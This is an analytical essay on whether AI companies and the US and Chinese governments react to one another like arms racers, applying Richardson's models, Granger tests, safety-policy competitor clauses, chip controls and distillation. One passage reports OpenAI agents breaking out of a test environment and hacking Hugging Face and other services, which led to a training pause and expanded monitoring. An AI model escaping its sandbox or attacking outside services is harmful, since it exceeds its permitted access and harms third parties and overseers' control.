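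Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, draw on Wohlstetter to argue that American programmes did not drive Soviet ones. They quote Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Richardson's equations allow this pattern, because in them a state responds to how much its rival has. A state that is behind will therefore keep arming for a while even after its rival stops.

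A better counterexample is the Soviet deployment of SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe. The United States responded by deploying its own missiles, and the two countries then agreed to eliminate the whole class in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Trachtenberg and colleagues credit the American deployment with making the treaty possible. If they are right, more American arming led to less Soviet arming, which would make *l* negative in Richardson's second equation. With *k* positive, *kl* would be negative and the race would be stable.

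Their book is partly a defence of current American nuclear modernisation, and many of the former officials they interviewed had helped run the policies in question. They also argue against a strong thesis, that American decisions were the main cause of Soviet ones. They accept that the two countries took account of each other's forces, and they describe much of the American effort as a response to the Soviet build-up, so their own account includes American reactions to Soviet actions.

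### Domestic reasons for arming

Governments also buy weapons because people at home want them to. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the quantity of Soviet weapons had more to do with a vast defence industry that needed steady production. In the United States, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, blamed a "technological exuberance" that overwhelmed other considerations in national policy.

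In Richardson's equations, domestic pressure is hard to separate from grievance because a lobby that adds 10 to a state's arming every year has the same effect as a grievance of 10.

Domestic groups also influence how large the foreign threat appears. In December 1960, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 1,200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1965. This was far more than Army and Navy intelligence expected, and the actual number was 209. The Air Force operated America's intercontinental missiles and stood to gain if Congress believed the higher figure. Spending that Congress approves because of such an estimate is both a reaction to the Soviet Union and a success for a domestic interest, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

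The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s has the same problem. The CIA's history attributes it to leaders who were willing to make sacrifices to match or exceed American missile forces. But it also says that Nikita Khrushchev had held total defence spending fairly steady by cutting conventional forces to pay for missiles, and that opposition to this grew within the Soviet military. His colleagues removed him in 1964 and began to expand both missile and conventional forces. The timing fits Khrushchev's fall as well as it fits a delayed reaction to the United States.

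A country may also appear to be reacting to its rival when it is responding to a third country. After border clashes with China in 1969, the Soviet Union increased its army divisions facing China from 15 to more than 50 by the early 1980s. In a model that includes only the Soviet Union and the United States, that growth would either look like a reaction to the United States or go unexplained. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that researchers cannot study two countries in isolation from the wider strategic situation.

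### Responses to arms that do not yet exist

Weapons take years to build, so a sensible government responds to what it expects its rival to have. The Greek response to the Ottoman dreadnoughts is an extreme case, because the Ottoman navy never received the ships. Britain seized them for its own fleet when the First World War began, so a dataset of ships in service would omit the Ottoman dreadnoughts that Greece was responding to.

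The political scientists Michael McGinnis and John Williams argued that US-Soviet arming had become institutionalised. Officials, legislators and interest groups on each side had strong reasons to forecast what the other would do, and they built those forecasts into long-term policy. If the forecasts are accurate, this year's American budget already allows for next year's Soviet increase, and only surprises produce a visible response. Two governments could therefore be watching each other closely even if the figures showed little sign that one side's arming in one year caused the other's in the next.

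Anticipation is a plausible reason why simple tests of the action-reaction model fail, but it also makes the model harder to refute. If two governments' budgets show no response to each other, it could mean that neither government is reacting, or that each fully anticipated the other's spending. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence of what each government expected at the time, such as the intelligence estimates that Garthoff used.

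### Statistical tests of reaction

Most attempts to estimate Richardson's equations from real data have failed. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have found consistent evidence of the action-reaction pattern. Even the US-Soviet results depend on how researchers set up the model. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) tested pairs of potential adversaries and found that some seemed to be racing, while others set their military spending independently.

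Some of the difficulty is statistical. Arms races are short and budgets are annual, so researchers have few observations. In *Econometrics and Arms Races*, Rattinger (1976) points out that a model with four explanatory variables and six years of data has to account for more than 99% of the variation before its fit is statistically significant. He also notes that a model of the Middle East arms race up to 1965 fitted the data impressively, but many of its coefficients were not significant because the explanatory variables had moved together. The model could therefore predict the spending without showing what had caused it.

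Errors that persist from year to year cause another problem. Suppose that a share *p* of a state's spending carries over from one year to the next, and that the model's errors in successive years have a correlation of *r*. Rattinger shows that the usual estimate of the carry-over then approaches:

(p + r) / (1 + pr)

If both are 0.5, the estimate is 0.8, and more years of data will not correct it. A researcher would greatly overestimate how closely the state followed its own past, and could easily miss a rival's influence.

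Greece and Turkey are among the most studied pairs, and the results conflict. *Breaking the Stalemate* (Nioutsikos et al., 2023) lists eight studies that found signs of competitive arming and six that argued against it. The count means less than it seems to, because the economist Christos Kollias wrote or co-wrote four of the eight. A 2002 review by Jurgen Brauer found indications of a race from 1960 to the mid-1980s, with Greece reacting to Turkish spending, and concluded that this line of research had reached diminishing returns.

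Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found evidence that the two countries' military spending is cointegrated, meaning that each series may vary widely over time but some combination of the two stays fairly steady. The relationship did not have the form that Richardson's model predicts. Both countries belong to NATO, which could link their budgets without either country reacting to the other.

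The strength of reaction may also change over time. Dunne and Smith argue that there is no theoretical reason to expect constant coefficients, and that most of the evidence suggests they vary. If Greece responded strongly to Turkey until the mid-1980s and weakly afterwards, a study of the whole period would find a moderate reaction that did not occur in either part. Two careful studies could therefore reach different results only because they covered different years.

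Many of these studies rely on a Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger. To test whether Turkey's spending influences Greece's, a researcher first predicts each year's Greek spending from earlier Greek spending, then adds earlier Turkish spending to see if the predictions improve. With a delay of one year the equation is:

Greek spending this year = c + p × (Greek spending last year) + q × (Turkish spending last year) + error

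If the researcher can reject the hypothesis that *q* is zero, Turkish spending "Granger-causes" Greek spending. Smith and Dunne (2010), in *Military expenditure and granger causality*, stress the limits of this test. It shows whether one series helps to predict another, which is not what people usually mean by a cause. They wrote about military spending and the economy, but the same limits apply to the budgets of two rivals. The result can change with the number of years of delay, the other variables in the equation, the treatment of trends and the period covered.

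A positive result can come from a common cause that reaches one country first. If a crisis elsewhere in Europe raised Turkish spending in one year and Greek spending in the next, Turkish spending would help predict Greek spending even if Greece had ignored Turkey. Adding a measure of the crisis to the equation might remove the effect, but the researcher would have to think of it.

A negative result is no more conclusive. The test will miss a reaction that happens within the same year, or one that takes ten years if the researcher allows for a delay of only three. Anticipation can also reverse who appears to be reacting to whom. If Greece learned of a Turkish order and paid for its own ships before Turkey's payments fell due, Greek spending would rise first, and Turkey could appear to be reacting to Greece.

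## Whether AI companies and governments react to their rivals

Two competitors can speed up at the same time because of a common outside cause, so growth on both sides is not enough to show that they are reacting to each other. The response should come after the rival's move, or after news that the move is coming. It should be of the same kind or a similar size, and it should commit money or other resources rather than consist only of a speech. It should also be something the competitor was not already going to do, which is usually the hardest condition to check.

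The Stargate project shows why it is hard to tell from timing alone whether a company is reacting to a rival. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A day later OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. But a project of that size could not have been planned in a day, and the press had reported an early version of it in March 2024.

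### Release dates

Arbel and Tokson interpret R1 as a reaction to OpenAI's o1, which came out four months earlier, in September 2024. Researchers had long speculated that models would do better if they used more computing power on each answer, and o1 showed competitors that this worked. The timing is consistent with a reaction, and both models clearly take the same approach.

DeepSeek might have developed R1 even without o1. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company had its first convincing results on reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before it released o1. If DeepSeek had started from nothing when o1 came out in September 2024, it would have had less than a third of that time to do the same work before releasing R1. Knowing that the approach worked would have saved a lot of effort, but DeepSeek had also already published, in February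 2024, the reinforcement learning method (a way of training a model by rewarding successful attempts) that it later used for R1. o1 probably brought R1 forward by some months rather than causing it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thought R1 was unsurprising. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, report his argument that the model was on the same progress curve as everyone else's, about where one would expect a company that was catching up to be. If so, DeepSeek would have appeared to follow OpenAI even if it had paid OpenAI no attention. In the other direction, OpenAI's o3, a stronger successor to o1, was not a response to R1, because OpenAI had announced it a few weeks before R1 came out.

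Meta's behaviour is better evidence of reaction. Arbel and Tokson write that after R1's release Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it. If the reports are right, this meets every condition: it came after R1, it concerned the same techniques, it took engineers away from other work, and Meta would have had no reason to do it without R1. DeepSeek had itself borrowed from Meta, building some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models.

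Release dates alone are much weaker evidence, because companies now release models so often. Suppose four companies each release a major model every four months, on unrelated schedules. When a fifth company releases one, the chance that a given competitor follows within a month is 25%, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 68%. The chance that at least one follows within a week is about 21%, so two launches in the same week will happen fairly regularly by coincidence.

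A company can move a launch by a few weeks without changing what it is building. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A launch timed to overshadow a rival's would therefore be evidence of competition for attention and customers, but might be very weak evidence about the pace of research.

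Individual cases can't show how often companies react to rivals. Researchers could test whether a release becomes more likely in the weeks after a rival's, allowing for things that affect every company, such as trade conferences and chip deliveries. They could study investment with the kind of Granger test that economists have applied to military budgets, but the present boom has lasted only about thirteen quarters, and companies pay for data centres long after deciding to build them. The most useful data would be the launch dates and budgets each company had planned before its rival acted, but companies keep those secret.

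### What executives say about rivals' spending

In 2026 Amazon's Andy Jassy and Tencent's Martin Lau explained their companies' investment to shareholders by talking about customers and new businesses, not their rivals' investment. Executives who set their investment by their rivals' might be expected to say so. On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came closer to describing a race when he said that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting. He did not say that Google was matching anyone's budget, but his remark makes more sense if Google has competitors, because if it were the only company selling AI, most customers it could not serve this year would still be there next year.

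Investors had a reason to ask about DeepSeek after it released R1, because it had reported very low training costs. On Meta's earnings call on 29 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that his company was still digesting what DeepSeek had done and hoped to adopt some of its advances. He thought it was too early to say what R1 meant for capital expenditure, and Meta kept to its plan of spending $60 billion to $65 billion that year.

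Executives have reasons to play down rivalry in front of shareholders, since spending to keep up with Microsoft sounds reckless compared with spending to meet customers' demand for computing power. Their silence about rivals is therefore weak evidence that they ignore them.

Pachocki is more direct in an essay on AI safety. He writes that OpenAI sought much more computing power than it had planned because its leaders believed this was the only way to be at the frontier of AI research. He gives the same reason for its current focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. The frontier is wherever the leading competitor is, so being there is a relative target in Huntington's sense, and a company with this target has to speed up when a rival does. But OpenAI had also seen several of its own projects improve with scale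 before it decided to seek more computing power, so it would have had a reason to do so even without competitors.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish policies on how they will handle models with dangerous capabilities, and all three policies take competitors into account.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires matching safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *Updating our Preparedness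 Framework* presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025 and was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability.

OpenAI's clause limits how far a developer can lower its safeguards, because they must stay more protective than the rival's. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and their safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. Two have the clause and score 8, while the third has no policy and scores 3. The first two could drop to just above 3 if they judged that this added little risk. If all three had the clause and scored 8, none could lower its safeguards first. Companies with this clause therefore can't start a race to the bottom among themselves, but one developer with weak safeguards can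 allow all of them to lower theirs.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes competitors in its assessment of risk. When Google decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. That passage doesn't require Google to announce such a judgement or to stay ahead of the other developers. Under the framework, matching the security of similar models can also be enough to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. However, Google does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for releasing models that could greatly speed up AI research.

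Anthropic has changed its policy the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026 and now makes commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

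| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could also afford | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |
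| Anthropic is not clearly ahead and a competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The first two commitments apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The fourth row describes the situation one would expect in a close race, where the old promise to pause would have hurt Anthropic the most.

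The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic dropped several earlier promises, including one to stop if going further would be dangerous. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, thought it had been a mistake to make such specific commitments. Anthropic might therefore have dropped some of them even without competitors. But Anthropic itself says that a collective action problem drove the change, and a company is unlikely to state more plainly that it is reacting to its rivals.

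Unusually, Anthropic reacted to a situation that it says "has not yet arisen" but thinks is likely enough to prepare for. A test for responses that follow a rival's move would miss this, just as tests on Cold War budgets could miss governments that planned around forecasts. The second and third rows also allow for the opposite reaction, in which a careful competitor makes Anthropic more careful.

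### Chip controls and China's response

A government worried about a rival's progress can build more itself or make it harder for the rival to build. Only building more adds to its own strength, which the definitions of an arms race all involve. In Richardson's model, matching a rival is the reaction term in a state's own equation, whereas obstruction slows growth in the rival's equation. The table sorts the main moves over AI chips and models into these two types.

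| Date | Move | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them | Obstruction |
| October 2023 | The US extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them | Obstruction |
| May 2024 | China sets up its third state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan | Matching |
| 2 December 2024 | The US restricts the high-speed memory that AI chips need and blacklists 140 more organisations | Obstruction |
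| 3 December 2024 | China bans exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in electronics and weapons | Obstruction |
| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Obstruction |
| July 2025 | The US agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20 again | Relaxation |
| September 2026 | US security agencies accuse six Chinese AI companies of copying American models | Obstruction |
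| November 2026 | The US requires licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Obstruction |

The exchange of December 2024 is very good evidence that China was reacting to the United States. China responded within a day with the same kind of measure, although its exporters lost American customers. Its commerce ministry is very unlikely to have chosen that week by coincidence.

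Similarly, on 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and on 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures in November. Each government was therefore watching the other closely, but they responded with trade restrictions rather than by arming. Some of the other moves had different targets. The October 2023 rule, for instance, was as much a response to Nvidia, an American company, as to anything Beijing had done.

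China's effort to make its own chips is closer to what political scientists mean by a build-up. The American controls gave China a reason to hurry, but the effort began before them. China set up its first state chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with about 204 billion (47% more), and a third in 2024 that was 69% larger than the second. The regular five-year interval and the larger increase in the third fund suggest that the controls enlarged a programme that would have existed without them. But two growth rates are too few to establish this, and even the 2019 fund came a few months after the United States had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

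When the United States relaxed its restrictions in July 2025 and let China buy the H20 again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that China was not building its own chips only because it could not buy American ones. The authorities may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, or they may have concluded that Washington could cut them off again at any time. Either way, lifting the restrictions could not reverse all of their effects.

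American policy after R1 was less consistent than the reaction in the press. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and Amodei cited R1 as a reason to further reduce Chinese access to advanced chips. Three months after the release, the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, and the timing and target fit a reaction to DeepSeek. But it dropped the restriction three months later, and in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the considerably more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. DeepSeek had not become less capable, so trade negotiations and Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market seem to explain the reversal better than a reaction to DeepSeek does.

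Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States should have reacted to R1 in the opposite way, by slowing down and negotiating. A country that is far ahead can expect to win, so racing may be worthwhile. If the two countries are level, each has a real chance of losing, and a country that dislikes risk should prefer an agreement. Goldstein and Salib also consider contests with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. In these contests, extra investment is worth least when the two sides are level, because the first steps gain little and the rival can match them. Washington did not follow their advice, but the argument shows that closely watching a rival need not lead to faster building.

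### Distillation and rented chips

Distillation easily meets the hardest condition for reaction, because a developer can train only on the outputs of a model that already exists. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found suggest that Chinese developers have distilled its models on a large scale. Earlier, according to Arbel and Tokson, DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek had distilled its GPT-4o model, but Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI did not publish its evidence.

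Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. If the American official is right, much of China's progress depends directly on American releases, and slower American progress would slow China as well.

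American companies have responded by trying to stop the copying. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's reasoning from users. Pachocki says this was partly to prevent distillation, but mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Security* news page also lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

The November 2026 rule is part of a longer series of responses, each of which would have been pointless without the one before. The United States stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips, so some of them rented the same chips in other countries. A notice of a newer analysis, which appears beside CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), dates the release of the rule against these rentals to 16 November. The rule took effect three days later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown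 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips rented abroad.

The United States and China are reacting to each other, but it is hard to call this an arms race. Chinese companies such as Moonshot are trying to acquire computing power, and the American government is trying to withhold it, which doesn't give the government any more chips of its own.

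### Cheaper chips and different goals

Falling prices alone could make both countries look as if they were racing. If the price of a given amount of computing power fell by 30% a year, and an American and a Chinese company each kept their budgets flat, each could buy 43% more computing power every year, more than five times the growth the 8% rule requires. Pachocki writes that progress in AI comes mainly from increasing computational power, so the two companies' models would also improve together. Rising demand would add to this effect by giving both companies a reason to increase their budgets.

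Events that affect only one side help to separate these explanations. Tencent's capital expenditure fell in the third quarter of 2025 because it could not get enough chips, while the big American companies were raising theirs. This shows that the supply of chips can determine the timing of Chinese investment regardless of what American companies do. It doesn't establish whether Tencent was setting its spending mainly in response to its rivals, because Tencent may well have wanted to spend more.

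China's government may also be aiming to spread AI through society rather than to build the most capable model. CNAS argues that countries gain most from AI this way, and that beating Chinese models on benchmarks won't by itself give the United States a lasting advantage. CNAS is advising Washington, but Chinese policy already leans toward wide adoption. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council published in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are absolute, since China could meet them whatever the United States did.

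Premier Li Qiang introduced China's "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, well before the White House released its AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan came out about five weeks after the American one, but this timing is weak evidence that it was a reply. A government focused on adoption also has less need to match each new American model, because a model a few months old is good enough for most factories and offices.

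That describes the central government's published priorities better than it describes Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying to keep up with the frontier, and the state is funding the chip industry that would let them do so. The two aims are compatible, and China may be pursuing adoption through its ministries and the frontier through its companies.

### Slowing down alone

If competitors set their pace by one another, none should slow down while the others keep going. But OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

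OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as it takes to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

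By OpenAI's own account, the pause was a sacrifice. OpenAI paused because of an accident at the company and the capabilities of its own model, not because of a rival, so in Richardson's terms the pause looks more like fatigue than reaction. It was also short. On 1 September, two weeks after describing the pause, OpenAI was already setting out its safeguards for releasing Astra. The lead over Chinese developers is measured in months, so a delay of a few weeks uses up little of it. The delay is a bigger risk against Anthropic and Google, and suspending the largest training run was a more serious sacrifice than the two-week delay.

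Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no company could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

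This is direct testimony that rivals affect the pace, from people in a position to know. They also had some interest in saying it, because a limit on every company would disadvantage a leading company less than restraining itself alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes the same position, favouring collective action among companies together with government incentives. Yet OpenAI paused by itself within weeks of the petition, and in September Pachocki promised that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Companies can evidently pause briefly despite competitive pressure, but whether they can sustain a long pause is unknown because no leading company has tried.

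In November, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic said that month that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than either company's statement, since Anthropic had already lost time by it. Employees at several companies, however, told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

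AI companies could slow their releases without slowing development. Mills reports a debate within both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, so a company that withheld its best model from customers could still use it to build the next one. The company would lose revenue, but competitors could not distil the model or learn from its release. Rivals that saw no new release might wrongly think the company had slowed down.

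In November, OpenAI published some of its internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". A company concerned only with staying ahead would have kept them secret. If Anthropic and Google now published theirs, that would also be a reaction to a rival, and it would make an agreed slowdown easier to check.

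## Whether the competitors see each other as threats

A government can closely watch and even copy a rival's AI without believing that the rival is dangerous. Showing that competitors see each other as threats therefore requires separate evidence, and much of what people offer as evidence is only talk of a race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This describes AI as a race, but competitors such as athletes and supermarkets can race without seeing each other as threats. Vice President Vance went further when he warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He expressed fear of a rival's AI, and that fear could come true without China attacking anyone. Fear of attack is the narrower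 belief that the other side may use force, with or without AI.

Political scientists ask whether each side sees the other's military forces as a threat. Fear of attack by a rival is direct evidence that a side does. Fear of a rival's AI is also evidence if the AI could strengthen the rival's forces. Calling AI development a race is not evidence that either side feels threatened in this way.

### The phrase from 2015 to 2026

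The signatories of the 2015 open letter wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, so they saw an arms race as something to prevent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, announced the letter, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

Within two years people were using the phrase for AI as a whole. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites both as examples of growing "arms race" rhetoric, although the Chinese plan also promised a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society". Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to the same plan. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the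 Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

An AI race was the subject of a warning in 2015, but the White House made winning one official policy on 23 July 2025. In the first line of its AI Action Plan, it declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it promised to win as the country had won the space race. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the idea of an AI race to Western notions of winner-takes-all capitalism. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Putin's remark, or with Xi Jinping's statement to the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition.

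Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used the term "AI arms race" in the strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that "speed wins", told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and judged moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share its users' aims.

Hegseth named no country, although the tone suggests fear of a particular enemy. He attributed the race to the pace of innovation in America's private sector. One of his most concrete targets was to give the armed forces the latest models within 30 days of public release. That deadline depends on when American companies release their models, so the Pentagon would have to meet it even if China stopped building models. The phrase "arms race" appears once, in a passage about making software components easy to replace.

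Hegseth may have been more specific in the strategy's classified annex. The U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* quotes an Air Force official, Susan Davenport, on staying "decisively ahead of pacing threats". "Pacing threat" is the Pentagon's term for a rival it measures its own forces against, and in recent years has usually meant China.

Outside the Pentagon, Americans mostly talk about falling behind China. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country behind China on AI would be behind "everywhere: economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, describes Washington as committed to an economic and technological race. These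 statements are good evidence that American leaders fear China's AI, but weaker evidence that they fear China will use it to attack.

### What Chinese leaders and planners say

Chinese planners write about AI much less dramatically. The "AI Plus" plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article for the *People's Daily*. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

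Officials could write bland plans to hide a more ambitious one, so the government's actions are better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would need. Rendall and colleagues also do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls they would expect in a race to superintelligence.

A country can feel threatened without racing to build AGI, and Chinese leaders have often said that they feel threatened. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority. It warned that Chinese forces faced "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap, and it expected "intelligent warfare" soon. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. For about a decade, Chinese military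 writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is central to fighting, and much of their early work was commentary on American programmes.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The National Institute for Public Policy treats Beijing's actions that day as a response to American policy. But Li was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai and would probably have made a similar proposal anyway. China gave up little by making the offer and looked more reasonable than Washington, so the offer is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

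The American and Chinese governments see each other as threats, and the fears on either side can be a reason to arm. American officials mostly fear that China will catch up and overtake the United States, while Chinese officials fear that the United States will hold China back and exploit its lead.

The American and Chinese armed forces probably saw each other as threats before AI mattered much, since each already planned for a possible war over Taiwan. In *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, Eslami, Vieira and colleagues (2025) reject the idea of a single AI arms race and describe several overlapping competitions, in which AI amplifies existing rivalries over nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. AI seems to amplify existing fears too. A Chinese general who worries about American AI is presumably worrying about the missiles and aircraft it would help to guide.

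### Strategy papers and opinion surveys

It is easy to pick statements by leaders that suit an argument. Schmid and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing 34 American, Chinese and EU strategy papers on the same points. The papers are fairly mild about threats. The American ones stress leadership and treat success as an advantage over others. The Chinese ones combine global pre-eminence with benefits for the wider economy and the fusion of civilian and military work. The EU mostly favours cooperation, though it reserves the right to react if its values are threatened. The papers mention weapons only occasionally, as when a Chinese one refers to "killer bees", presumably small armed drones.

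Schmid and colleagues suggest that politicians may talk of an arms race to preserve their country's lead or to draw attention to gaps in its skills. They advise dropping the metaphor because it oversimplifies AI development and risks escalation. But public strategy papers are poor evidence of whether countries fear each other. Several of these papers came from education, industry and science bodies, which have little reason to discuss an enemy's forces, and defence ministries keep much of what they write about opponents secret. Schmid and colleagues also note that the American government and industry have grown closer since 2025, after most of the papers appeared.

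For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed public opinion on military AI in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country found that defence system the least appropriate. Support for military AI was higher among people who thought AI benefited society and, to a lesser extent, among people with hawkish views on the use of force.

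Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found that they were more supportive. The researchers suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity, which would fit a race driven by fear. The questionnaire gives this reading little support, because the risks it listed were unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity, none of which is a foreign attack. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers on a seven-point scale, which would make answers to many of the questions correlate.

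The question closest to threat perception was how far respondents trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Among Americans, Jungherr and colleagues highlight a link between support for military AI and trust in the United States itself. If fear of China were the main reason Americans accepted military AI, distrust of China would probably stand out, but it is not among the national patterns they emphasise. Officials, who make defence plans and have access to intelligence, may be more or less afraid of China than the public is.

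### The perceptual dilemma

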